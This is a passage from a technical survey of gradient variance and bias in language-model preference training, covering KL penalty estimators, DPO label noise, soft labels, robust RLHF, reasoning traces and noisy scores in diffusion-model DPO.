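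The swap also changes which model is best. Under the intended objective, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$. Under the forward KL it is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\nu - r_\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\nu$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$. The intended objective leaves the worse response a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The forward KL leaves it about 1 in 21. So a change made for lower variance has altered how strongly the model acts on a preference, and no number of extra samples would undo it.

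For responses of many tokens, programs usually apply $k_3$ token by token to text the trained model wrote, whereas a true forward KL would average over text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Even a correct gradient for each token's own divergence is incomplete, because it omits the effect of choosing a token on later contexts, where the two models may disagree more.

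### Experiments on placement

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They began with a model of binary sequences small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Only $k_1$ in the reward gave an unbiased gradient estimate, and $k_3$ in the reward had the largest bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per problem and penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

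With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at some penalty weights for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Where it was stable, the results resembled training with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's expected gradient is zero. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every weight. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

Of these two, $k_1$ in the reward gave the better models. At a weight of 0.05, it raised Qwen's average scores relative to $k_3$ in the loss by 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the science tests (3.7%). Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule and makes the gradient unbiased. On Qwen, $k_3$ in both places beat $k_3$ in the loss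 alone and did best of all on the science tests. This is good evidence that the placement causes the problem rather than the estimator.

It is less clear that bias itself made the models worse. The comparisons hold the weight $\beta$ fixed, but different penalties can differ in strength at the same weight. Performance fell as the weight rose, and in a separate experiment on predicting the behaviour of computer code, training without any penalty did best. So $k_3$ in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the model more. Consistent with this, the Qwen models trained with $k_3$ in the loss had a lower forward KL from the reference model. Those trained with $k_1$ in the reward had lower entropy, meaning their outputs were less varied. Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance.

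Tang and Munos plotted reward against divergence, which avoided the problem of matching weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to its reference for the two divergences to behave alike. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little. The error therefore matters most in long training runs with a weak penalty, where the model moves furthest. None of these experiments trained a model on human preferences, so it is unclear how much the placement matters there.

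### Less noise with the same penalty

Liu argues that GRPO chose $k_3$ by criteria for estimating a value, overlooking that the term is used as a loss. Several corrections keep the penalty in the loss. One replaces $k_3$ with $k_2$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid, "k3+", that has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. Since only the gradient of a loss affects training, k3+ should train the same model as $k_2$ and differ only in the logged penalty value.

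*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses another correction. It multiplies each token's $k_3$ by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the response. On fresh responses this ratio equals 1, so the value does not change. But the gradient of the ratio is the token's score $S$, so differentiating the product gives $\nabla_\theta k_3 + k_3 S$, which contains both terms. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected version put unbounded weight on tokens the model had come to avoid and made training unstable. The correction fixes the gradient of each token's own penalty but still omits the token's effect on the penalties of later tokens.

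To include those effects, a program can put $k_1$ in the reward and then reduce the variance of the gradient directly. A token cannot influence the log-ratios of the tokens before it, so the products of its score with those earlier log-ratios average zero. Dropping them removes almost half the terms:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s\ge t} k_{1,s}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Subtracting the average $k_1$ of the other responses in the batch, as RLOO does with rewards, also keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos found that each technique sped up learning compared with the plain gradient for whole responses.

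The Rao-Blackwellized version of this gradient is

$$\sum_t \Big(\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}_t + \mathrm{KL}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)\Big).$$

Differentiating the Rao-Blackwellized estimate directly would give only $\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}_t$ and omit the effect of earlier words on later contexts. PPO also reuses responses from a slightly older model and reweights them by the ratio of new to old probabilities. Amini and colleagues warn that averaging over the old model's next-word probabilities inside the reweighted formula biases the estimate, because the reweighting then corrects for the sampled words but not for the words in the average.

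## DPO on ordinary language models

DPO has no separate KL penalty to estimate. The reference model enters only through the preference score, which can be computed exactly for an ordinary language model by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. Computing the gradient for the same labelled pair twice therefore gives the same result, unless training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

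The remaining noise comes from how the pair came to exist. Somebody chose a prompt $x$, a model wrote two responses $a$ and $b$, and an annotator picked one. If $g$ is the gradient of a random pair, its variance splits into a part for each of these steps:

$$\mathbb{V}[g] = \underbrace{\mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}(g\mid x)\big]}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}(g\mid x,a,b)\,\big|\,x\big]}_{\text{responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{V}\big[g\mid x,a,b\big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

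A batch of $m$ independent pairs divides all three parts of the variance by $m$, but repeated passes through a fixed dataset do not average out the randomness in its responses and labels, which stay the same on every pass.

### What a pair cancels

A preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt is a shared random draw, as in common random numbers. Anything that depends only on the prompt drops out of the reward gap, including the constant $Z(x)$ and an annotator's tendency to rate every answer to a certain kind of question poorly. If both responses open with the same sentence, its tokens have the same log-probabilities and gradients in each, so they cancel too. The cancellation stops at the first word that differs, because the contexts differ from then on.

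If the current model wrote both responses independently, sharing a prompt does not reduce the variance of the difference between their whole-response gradients. Each score $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has mean zero given the prompt, and the two scores are uncorrelated, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances.

Sharing the prompt does help when another model wrote both responses. Their average score then points toward imitating that model instead of being zero, and this common part cancels in the difference. The averages do not cancel when the two responses come from different models. In the datasets Lambert describes, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small one wrote every rejected response, so part of the gradient teaches the model being trained to write like the large one.

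### The noise in a single vote

Let $p$ be the probability that annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $z$ be 1 if the annotator who labelled the pair chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Write $s$ for the preference score of $a$ over $b$, and $d=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)$. The DPO loss is $-z\log\sigma(s)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-s)$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s)-z$, and the gradient of $s$ is $\beta d$, so

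$$g = \beta\,\big(\sigma(s)-z\big)\,d.$$

For a fixed pair of responses, only $z$ is random. It has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid x,a,b] = \beta\,\big(\sigma(s)-p\big)\,d, \qquad \mathbb{V}[g\mid x,a,b] = \beta^2\,p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2.$$

At the first training step, $s=0$, so the squared length of the mean gradient is $\beta^2(p-\tfrac12)^2\|d\|^2$. Adding the variance from label noise gives $\tfrac14\beta^2\|d\|^2$ for any $p$. The next table shows how that total divides into signal and noise, in units of $\beta^2\|d\|^2$.

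| Reward gap | $p$ | Signal | Label noise | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.053 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.205 | 0.045 | 18% |

With a reward gap of 1, nearly four fifths of the squared gradient comes from randomness in a single preference label. This share grows during training because the signal goes to zero as $\sigma(s)$ approaches $p$, while the noise factor $p(1-p)$ stays constant. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help because it scales both parts equally.

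### Training on probabilities instead of votes

The gradient is linear in the label $z$, so replacing $z$ with its mean $p$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes the label noise completely. This is Rao-Blackwellization again, applied to the annotator. Averaging $M$ independent votes instead divides the variance from label noise by $M$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines its soft labels as such averages or takes them from a reward model. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) estimates $p$ from the number of votes on each side, so pairs with divided votes affect training less than pairs with a clear majority.

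Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, analyze how this affects training in general classification problems. If the network can represent the true probabilities, the gradient on every individual example is zero at the best parameters. Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can then converge to those parameters, whereas with ordinary labels it keeps fluctuating around them. The proofs need conditions related to convexity that a language model doesn't meet, but we can see from the formula for $g$ why the noise disappears at the optimum.

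In practice nobody knows $p$. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when human annotation is expensive there may be only one vote per pair, which leaves a reward model or an AI judge as the source of soft labels. Using an estimate $q$ shifts the mean gradient by $-\beta(q-p)d$. For a single pair, even a poor estimate is usually closer to $p$ than a vote is. At $p=0.73$ a vote is typically off by 0.44, and few preference models are that wrong. Over many pairs, votes can be more accurate because their errors are independent and average out. Over 100 similar pairs, the typical error of the average vote falls to about 0.044, while a preference model that overrates long answers by 0.1 on every pair is still off by 0.1.

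Proofs in this area therefore place a condition on the teacher, the model that supplies the probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) assumes that the teacher is unbiased on average when it proves a reduction in variance. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes two remedies from earlier work. One corrects the loss for the teacher's bias, and the other, cross-fitting, has the teacher label only examples it was not trained on. The teacher's calibration (whether its probabilities match actual frequencies) matters as well as its accuracy. In the best case that Morad and colleagues report, on image classification, a Bayesian teacher only 0.26 points more accurate than the standard one produced a student 4.27 points better. Another way of converting the teachers made all of them slightly less accurate but still improved the student in 11 of 12 pairings.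 A reward model chosen for ranking responses correctly may therefore be a poor source of soft labels.

Some methods adjust the labels without estimating $p$ for each pair. Conservative DPO (cDPO) replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this multiplies the label variance by 0.64, but it also pulls every target towards one half. Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped and undoes the effect. With the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the target works out as

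$$\frac{z-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which is 1.125 or −0.125 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its average is the probability before flipping, so the bias is gone, but the division multiplies the label variance by 1.56. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the top of the range that the guide considers realistic, the factor is 2.8. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several more remedies, including ROPO, which shrinks the gradients of doubtful pairs and filters some of them out.

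Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested soft labels directly in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Their method, DP3O, first trains a separate preference model on the same pairs, then runs DPO with a mixture of the original label and that model's probability. They prove that using the true probabilities would lower the variance of the training loss, and that using estimates adds a penalty proportional to the estimation error. In the main test, a large reward model replaced the human annotators, so the true $p$ was known. The table gives the average win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model against two sets of responses, with some labels flipped deliberately.

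| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| cDPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| rDPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Iterative DPO generates new responses in each round and uses the preference model to select the best and worst. It outperformed the other methods when labels were clean, but its performance collapsed when the preference model had been trained on badly corrupted labels, because it converts that model's predictions back into hard labels.

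DP3O beat plain DPO at every noise level, while constant smoothing did not beat it at any, so the information in the probabilities matters, not just their softness. Whether lower variance explains the gain is less certain. The separate preference model could not memorize randomly flipped labels, while a DPO-trained model could. The preference model's probabilities therefore pool evidence from many similar pairs, which would help even if gradient noise did no harm. The removed variance is also not strictly avoidable, because training took 1.55 hours instead of 0.92. Gains were smaller on real preference data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 19.3%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 15.5% to 15.3%.

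### Robust RLHF

A preference model can also reduce the noise from the responses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called VRPO. LLaDA 1.5 uses the same name for a different method, designed for masked diffusion models, so "Robust RLHF" is the less ambiguous label.

The method starts from the observation that the developer often knows which model wrote the responses, and can have it write more. Nobody has labelled the new responses, but an auxiliary preference model, trained beforehand, can guess the labels. Let $\ell(z;a,b)$ be the ordinary loss, and let $\bar\ell(a,b)$ be its average over labels according to the auxiliary model. Robust RLHF minimizes the average over the dataset of

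$$\ell(z;a,b) - \bar\ell(a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{a^*,b^*\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell(a^*,b^*)\big].$$

The last two terms form a control variate. If the reference model generated the dataset's responses, both terms have the same mean, so they cancel on average even if the auxiliary model is inaccurate. If the auxiliary model is accurate, the first two terms leave only the label noise, and the third is an average over all possible responses, so the variance from responses disappears and the variance from prompts and labels remains. DP3O instead uses soft labels, which remove the label noise but leave the response noise.

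Ye and colleagues prove that, for $n$ labelled pairs, their method gives the fitted parameters a smaller covariance than the ordinary loss does, provided that the auxiliary model's error shrinks as the dataset grows. The leading difference is $\frac1n A^{-1}HA^{-1}$, where $A$ measures the curvature of the loss and $H$ is the response part of the gradient covariance. When the trained model can match the annotators' probabilities exactly, $H$ is zero, because $\sigma(s)=p$ for every pair at the best parameters, which makes the average gradient zero whichever responses the dataset contains. The method therefore helps only when the model is misspecified, for instance because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward can reproduce.

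A second theorem connects this to the quality of the final policy. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward, $\bar\theta$ the parameters that an unlimited dataset would give, and $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones. If $J$ is at its maximum at $\bar\theta$, small errors in either direction lose reward, and a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shortfall}(\hat\theta)] \approx \text{shortfall}(\bar\theta) + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(-\nabla^2J(\bar\theta)\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\big).$$

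The shortfall is the reward lost relative to the best possible policy. A smaller variance makes the last term smaller. Ye and colleagues concede that the assumption about the maximum is restrictive. It fits DPO badly because the KL penalty is meant to keep DPO short of the highest reward. It is also least likely to hold under misspecification, the only case where the variance falls. Ye and colleagues give a second version that drops the assumption and compares upper limits on the shortfall.

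The experiments also depart from the theory by approximating the third term, an average over all responses, with one fresh pair per prompt. Suppose the auxiliary model is perfect and the response part of the gradient variance is $V$. With $K$ fresh pairs, the correction removes $V$ and adds $V/K$, so at $K=1$ it does not reduce the variance unless the program draws new pairs each time it returns to a prompt. By the control variate formula, the best coefficient with one fresh pair is $\tfrac12$, but the loss uses 1, which gives the same variance as no correction.

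The method nevertheless did well. On a synthetic task, steering a small model to write positive film reviews, it generally earned more reward than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model. Ye and colleagues also deliberately tested it with incorrect reference and auxiliary models. The expected reward was about 0.95 out of 1 when both models were correct, 0.8 to 0.95 when one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the method's responses to DPO's about 80% of the time, and to those from the same loss without the correction 81–84% of the time. The closest competitor was Dr. DPO, another method for noisy labels, which it beat in 53–64% of comparisons. Its advantage over DPO was smaller on a summarization dataset, where the reference model did not match the one that produced the data.

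These results are hard to attribute to variance reduction alone. The fresh pairs, which the reference model wrote and the auxiliary model labelled, may help because they are extra training data. The responses in the dialogue dataset came from other models, which the reference model had only learned to imitate, so the last two terms need not cancel and the expected gradient may have changed. The judge may also have favoured longer responses, since the example responses that Ye and colleagues print are mostly longer than DPO's. The lead over Dr. DPO on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2.9 points to 0.8 after adjustment for length.

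### Preference variance and label noise

Preference variance, the spread of $p$ over pairs of responses to one prompt, sounds like one more thing to reduce. For DPO it is the signal. If the same model wrote both responses, $p$ averages one half by symmetry, so the preference variance is the mean of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, the same factor that measured the signal in the table of reward gaps. The average label noise factor is what is left:

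$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \tfrac14 - \text{preference variance}.$$

A prompt with higher preference variance thus has more signal and less label noise. At the first step, a prompt with zero preference variance gives gradients that are just as long but are entirely noise. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of a prompt's expected gradient at that step is at most $\beta\sqrt{V\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2}$, where $V$ is the prompt's preference variance.

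The cube-root limit that Guo and colleagues prove is meant to hold throughout training. They divide the pairs into those with $p$ within some distance $c$ of one half, whose contribution is at most proportional to $c$, and the rest, which by Chebyshev's inequality make up at most a fraction (preference variance)$/c^2$ of all pairs. Choosing $c$ to minimize the total gives the cube root. However, the theorem takes $p$ from the trained model's own preference scores, which are all 0 at the start, so taken literally it would imply that the first gradient is zero for every prompt. The argument makes more sense for the probabilities behind the labels, which Guo and colleagues estimate in practice with a separate reward model and five responses per prompt.

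They then split two datasets by preference variance and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The top half beat the random half in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length. On two other datasets, they compared selection by preference variance with a common alternative, choosing the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. Preference variance did better with reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the same measure. The margins are modest, but nearly all favor preference variance, and they come from choosing prompts that a method designed to reduce gradient noise might discard.

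### Models that reason before answering

Exact likelihoods disappear again when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. People judge the answer $y$, but the model could have reached it through many different reasoning traces $r$, and its probability is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r).$$

The sum over traces has too many terms to compute. The usual shortcut keeps the one trace that came with each answer and applies DPO to the joint probability of trace and answer. The gradient therefore depends on which trace the model happened to write. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this dependence as a main obstacle to preference training for reasoning models.

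The shortcut is less crude than it looks. Differentiating the sum and dividing by it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(r\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)\big],$$

so a trace that the current model wrote on its way to $y$ gives an unbiased estimate of the answer's gradient. At the first training step, where every DPO weight is one half, the whole gradient is unbiased too. Bias enters later, because the weight then depends on the joint probabilities and because the stored traces no longer come from the current model.

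The proposed remedy, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), adds a second gradient. The program closes the reasoning section before the model can write anything in it, collects a new set of answers and preferences, and computes the DPO gradient $g_e$ for these pairs. It mixes this with the trace-based gradient $g_t$:

$$g_c = \alpha\,g_t + (1-\alpha)\,g_e.$$

Since $g_e involves no trace, mixing it with $g_t$ multiplies the variance due to traces by $\alpha^2$, which is a quarter at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. It also adds bias, because an answer without reasoning has a different probability from the same answer averaged over all reasoning. Suppose that $g_t$ is unbiased with variance $V$, and $g_e$ has no variance but a squared bias of $B$. The mean squared error of the mixture is $\alpha^2V+(1-\alpha)^2B$, which is smallest at $\alpha=B/(V+B)$. An even mixture has a lower error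 than $g_t$ alone only if $B$ is less than $3V$.

BVPO's theory gives a general formula for the best $\alpha$ and proves that the mixture at that value is at least as accurate as either gradient alone. But the formula requires the biases, which depend on a true gradient that nobody can compute. The experiments all used $\alpha=0.5$, and the guarantee doesn't apply to that choice. At that setting, BVPO is the same as ordinary DPO on a dataset with equal numbers of pairs with and without reasoning.

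The tests covered three reasoning models from DeepSeek. The second column of the table shows how many times larger the variance of a response's log-probability was with reasoning than without. The other columns show win rates in percent with reasoning on.

| Model | Variance ratio | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, BVPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
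| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 68.7 | 71.5 |

On both benchmarks, the gain over DPO is largest for the model with the highest variance ratio and smallest for the model with the lowest. This is consistent with trace noise being the problem, but only three models were tested, and the ratio measures the variance of log-probabilities rather than gradients. Training on general conversation did not damage the models' mathematical ability. Their average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with DPO.

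The pattern does not hold with reasoning switched off. In that mode, the 8-billion-parameter model, whose traces added little variance, gained 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, more than either of the other models. The simplest explanation is that half of BVPO's training pairs were generated with reasoning off. Some of the improvement with reasoning switched on may also come from the additional pairs. A run with the same number of pairs, all with traces, would help show how much the additional pairs contributed.

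## How noise inside the DPO loss becomes bias

Noise with mean zero normally averages out. It does not when each noisy number first passes through a curved function, and this happens in DPO whenever a program can only estimate the preference score, as with diffusion models. Write the estimate for one labelled pair as

$$\hat s = s + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e]=0, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e)=v,$$

where $s$ is the score computed from exact ELBOs and $e$ is the error due to the random draws. The estimate $\hat s$ is unbiased, but the loss and the gradient computed from it are biased.

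### The average loss is too high

Let $f(s)=-\log\sigma(s)$ be the DPO loss on the pair. Its derivatives are

$$f'(s) = -\sigma(-s), \qquad f''(s) = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s).$$

The second derivative is always positive, so the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. An error that lowers the score therefore adds more to the loss than an equal error in the other direction takes away. If the true score is 0 and the error is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the loss is 0.31 or 1.31. The average is 0.81, while the true loss is 0.69. For small errors of any distribution, a Taylor expansion gives

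$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] \approx f(s) + f'(s)\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \tfrac12 f''(s)\,\mathbb{E}[e^2] = f(s) + \frac v2\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s).$$

The excess is largest at $s=0$, where it is $v/8$, and falls to about $v/44$ at $s=\pm 3$. A lemma in *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) limits the excess to half the variance times the function's greatest curvature. That curvature is one quarter here, so the excess can never exceed $v/8$, however large the noise.

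When the noise is large, the excess is well below that ceiling, because the loss is nearly linear far from zero. If the noise is Gaussian and the true score is 0, the average loss grows roughly like $0.4\sqrt v$. Zhu and colleagues measured $v=2184$ when the trained model and the reference model used separate draws, which gives an average loss of about 19. Their training curves fit this calculation. The loss should start at 0.69, and it stayed near or below 1 with shared draws but was in the tens with separate ones.

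In Theorem 1 of LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for any amount of noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big|f(\hat s)-f(s)\big| \le \sqrt v, \qquad \operatorname{Var} f(\hat s) \le 4v.$$

Both bounds rest on the fact that the slope of $f$ is never steeper than 1, so the error in the loss cannot exceed the error in the score. The first is presented as a bound on bias, but it takes the absolute value before averaging, so it also counts random errors that would cancel over many pairs. The actual bias is often much smaller: at $v=0.01$, the first bound is 0.1, while the bias is at most 0.00125. The 4 in the second bound is unnecessary, because a variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number, which gives $\operatorname{Var}f(\hat s)\le\mathbb{E}[(f(\hat s)-f(s))^2]\le v$.

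### The flattened gradient weight

The excess loss depends on the score, so it also changes the gradient that training follows, whereas a constant excess would not. Each pair's gradient should have the weight $\sigma(-s)$, but training with a noisy score $\hat s$ uses $\sigma(-\hat s)$ instead.

The average of this noisy weight can be derived if the error is Gaussian. The logistic function is close to the normal distribution function $\Phi$ with its argument rescaled to give the same slope at zero:

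$$\sigma(z)\approx\Phi(az), \qquad a=\sqrt{\pi/8}.$$

Averaging $\Phi$ over Gaussian noise has an exact answer, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(-a(s+e))]=\Phi\big(-as/\sqrt{1+a^2v}\big)$. Converting back to the logistic function gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\hat s)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{-s}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

So on average, the program weights a pair as if its score were closer to zero than it is. The next table compares a pair that the model orders correctly (score 2) with one that it orders wrongly (score −2). The variances 44 and 2184 are averages that Zhu and colleagues measured in two of their settings.

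| Noise variance $v$ | Average weight at $s=2$ | Average weight at $s=-2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 5.4 |
| 44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 2184 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.1 |

Without noise, the pair that the model gets wrong has more than seven times the weight of the other. At $v=2184$, both weights average close to one half, though on any single step each is close to 0 or 1 with roughly equal probability. As the noise grows, DPO approaches the unweighted version that worked badly for Rafailov and colleagues.

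The same formula suggests where a long training run would converge if annotators preferred one response with probability $p$ and the model were trained on many labels for such pairs. Without noise, training settles where $\sigma(s)=p$, but with noise it settles where the average of $\sigma(\hat s)$ equals $p$, which requires a score $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ times as large. For a reward gap of 1, the model would end up with a score of 4.3 at $v=44$ and 29 at $v=2184$. If every pair had the same noise, the effect would be the same as training with a smaller $\beta$, and the model would move further from its reference. In practice, noise differs between pairs, so training would inflate some scores more than others.

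These results are derived rather than measured. They assume that the errors are Gaussian, that their variance stays fixed during training, and that the error in the weight is unrelated to the error in $\nabla_\theta\hat s$. The last assumption does not hold in ordinary DPO code.

### The weight and the score gradient share their noise

A training program computes $\hat s$ from some random time steps and masks, then differentiates the loss through the same calculation. The weight and the score gradient therefore depend on the same draws, and the average of their product differs from the product of their averages:

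$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla_\theta\hat s\big] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\hat s)]\,\nabla_\theta s + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\sigma(-\hat s),\,\nabla_\theta\hat s\big).$$

The covariance between the weight and the score gradient is a second source of bias, and it can outweigh the first. For example, a model might have one parameter $\theta$ and an estimated score that is $0$ or $2\theta$ with equal probability, so that the true score is $\theta$ and its gradient is 1. At $\theta=2$, the correct weighted gradient is 0.119. The two possible weights are 0.5 and 0.018, which average 0.259, more than twice the correct value. But the score gradient is 0 when the weight is 0.5 and 2 when the weight is 0.018, so the products average only 0.018, less than a sixth of the correct value. A long run with labels of probability $p$ would settle at half the correct score here, instead of exaggerating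 it.

For small noise, the combined effect on the expected gradient of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f(\hat s)] \approx \nabla_\theta f(s) + \frac v2 f'''(s)\,\nabla_\theta s + \frac12 f''(s)\,\nabla_\theta v.$$

The middle term is the flattened weight. The last term comes from the covariance and pushes the model toward parameters that make its score less noisy, whether or not they order the pair correctly. In the example, the noise grows with the score, so this term holds the score down. Something similar probably happens when the trained and reference models share draws, because the noise in the score then grows from zero as the models move apart. With separate draws, the noise is large from the start and may change little, so the flattened weight is more likely to dominate.

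*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same problem for KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. Its upper bound on the gradient bias has one part for noise in the weight and another for noise in the score gradient. The second part overstates the bias when the weight is precise, because a noisy score gradient multiplied by a fixed weight has no bias.

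Using one set of draws for the weight and another for the score gradient removes the covariance. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, this adds about a quarter to the compute for a DPO step, because the trained model must process both responses once more. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (He and Kasiviswanathan, 2023) starts from an estimator of this kind and points out that the weight is still biased. Splitting the draws can even increase the overall bias. In the one-parameter example, it gives 0.259, which is further from the correct value of 0.119 than the 0.018 that shared draws give.

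### Averages inside and outside the loss

Whether any of this counts as bias depends on what the training run is meant to minimize. There are two candidates:

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat s]\big), \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat s)\big].$$

$L_{\text{in}}$ averages the score over all possible draws and then applies the logistic loss. This is the DPO loss with exact ELBOs, and it is the target in LLaDA 1.5. $L_{\text{out}}$ applies the loss to each noisy score and then averages the results. Because the logistic loss is convex, $L_{\text{out}}$ is an upper bound on $L_{\text{in}}$.

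Image models usually train on $L_{\text{out}}$. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) writes out the derivation for Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO to these models. It defines an image's reward as an average over all the noisy paths that could have led to the image, which puts an average inside the logistic loss. Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity argument, then moves the average outside. The derivation also replaces the model's own paths, which are hard to sample given a finished image, with paths made by adding noise to that image. A sum over all $T$ time steps remains inside the loss. Lai and colleagues explain that a second use of Jensen's inequality allows the program to pick one time step at random and multiply its term by $T$.

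A single-draw gradient of $L_{\text{out}}$ is unbiased. The distribution of the time steps and noise does not depend on the model's parameters, so the average of $\nabla_\theta f(\hat s)$ equals the gradient of the average loss. The flattened weight and the covariance remain, but they are now part of the objective.

A program can use $K$ draws per pair in two ways. It can compute $K$ separate losses and average them, which lowers the gradient variance and leaves $L_{\text{out}}$ unchanged. Or it can average the $K$ scores first and compute one loss, which cuts the noise variance in the score to $v/K$ and so changes what the run minimizes. This second objective falls toward $L_{\text{in}}$ as $K$ rises. With Gaussian noise and $v=44$, the average weight at a score of 2 falls from 0.39 with one draw to about 0.25 with eight and 0.14 with 100.

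Coupling has the same effect. Using the same time step or noise for the preferred and rejected outputs does not change the mean of each ELBO estimate, so $L_{\text{in}}$ stays the same. But it changes the variance of their difference, and therefore $L_{\text{out}}$. The variance that coupling removes from the score is not avoidable variance in the strict sense, because removing it changes the expected gradient. Two implementations of the Diffusion-DPO loss may therefore have different objectives if only one reuses the noise across the two images.

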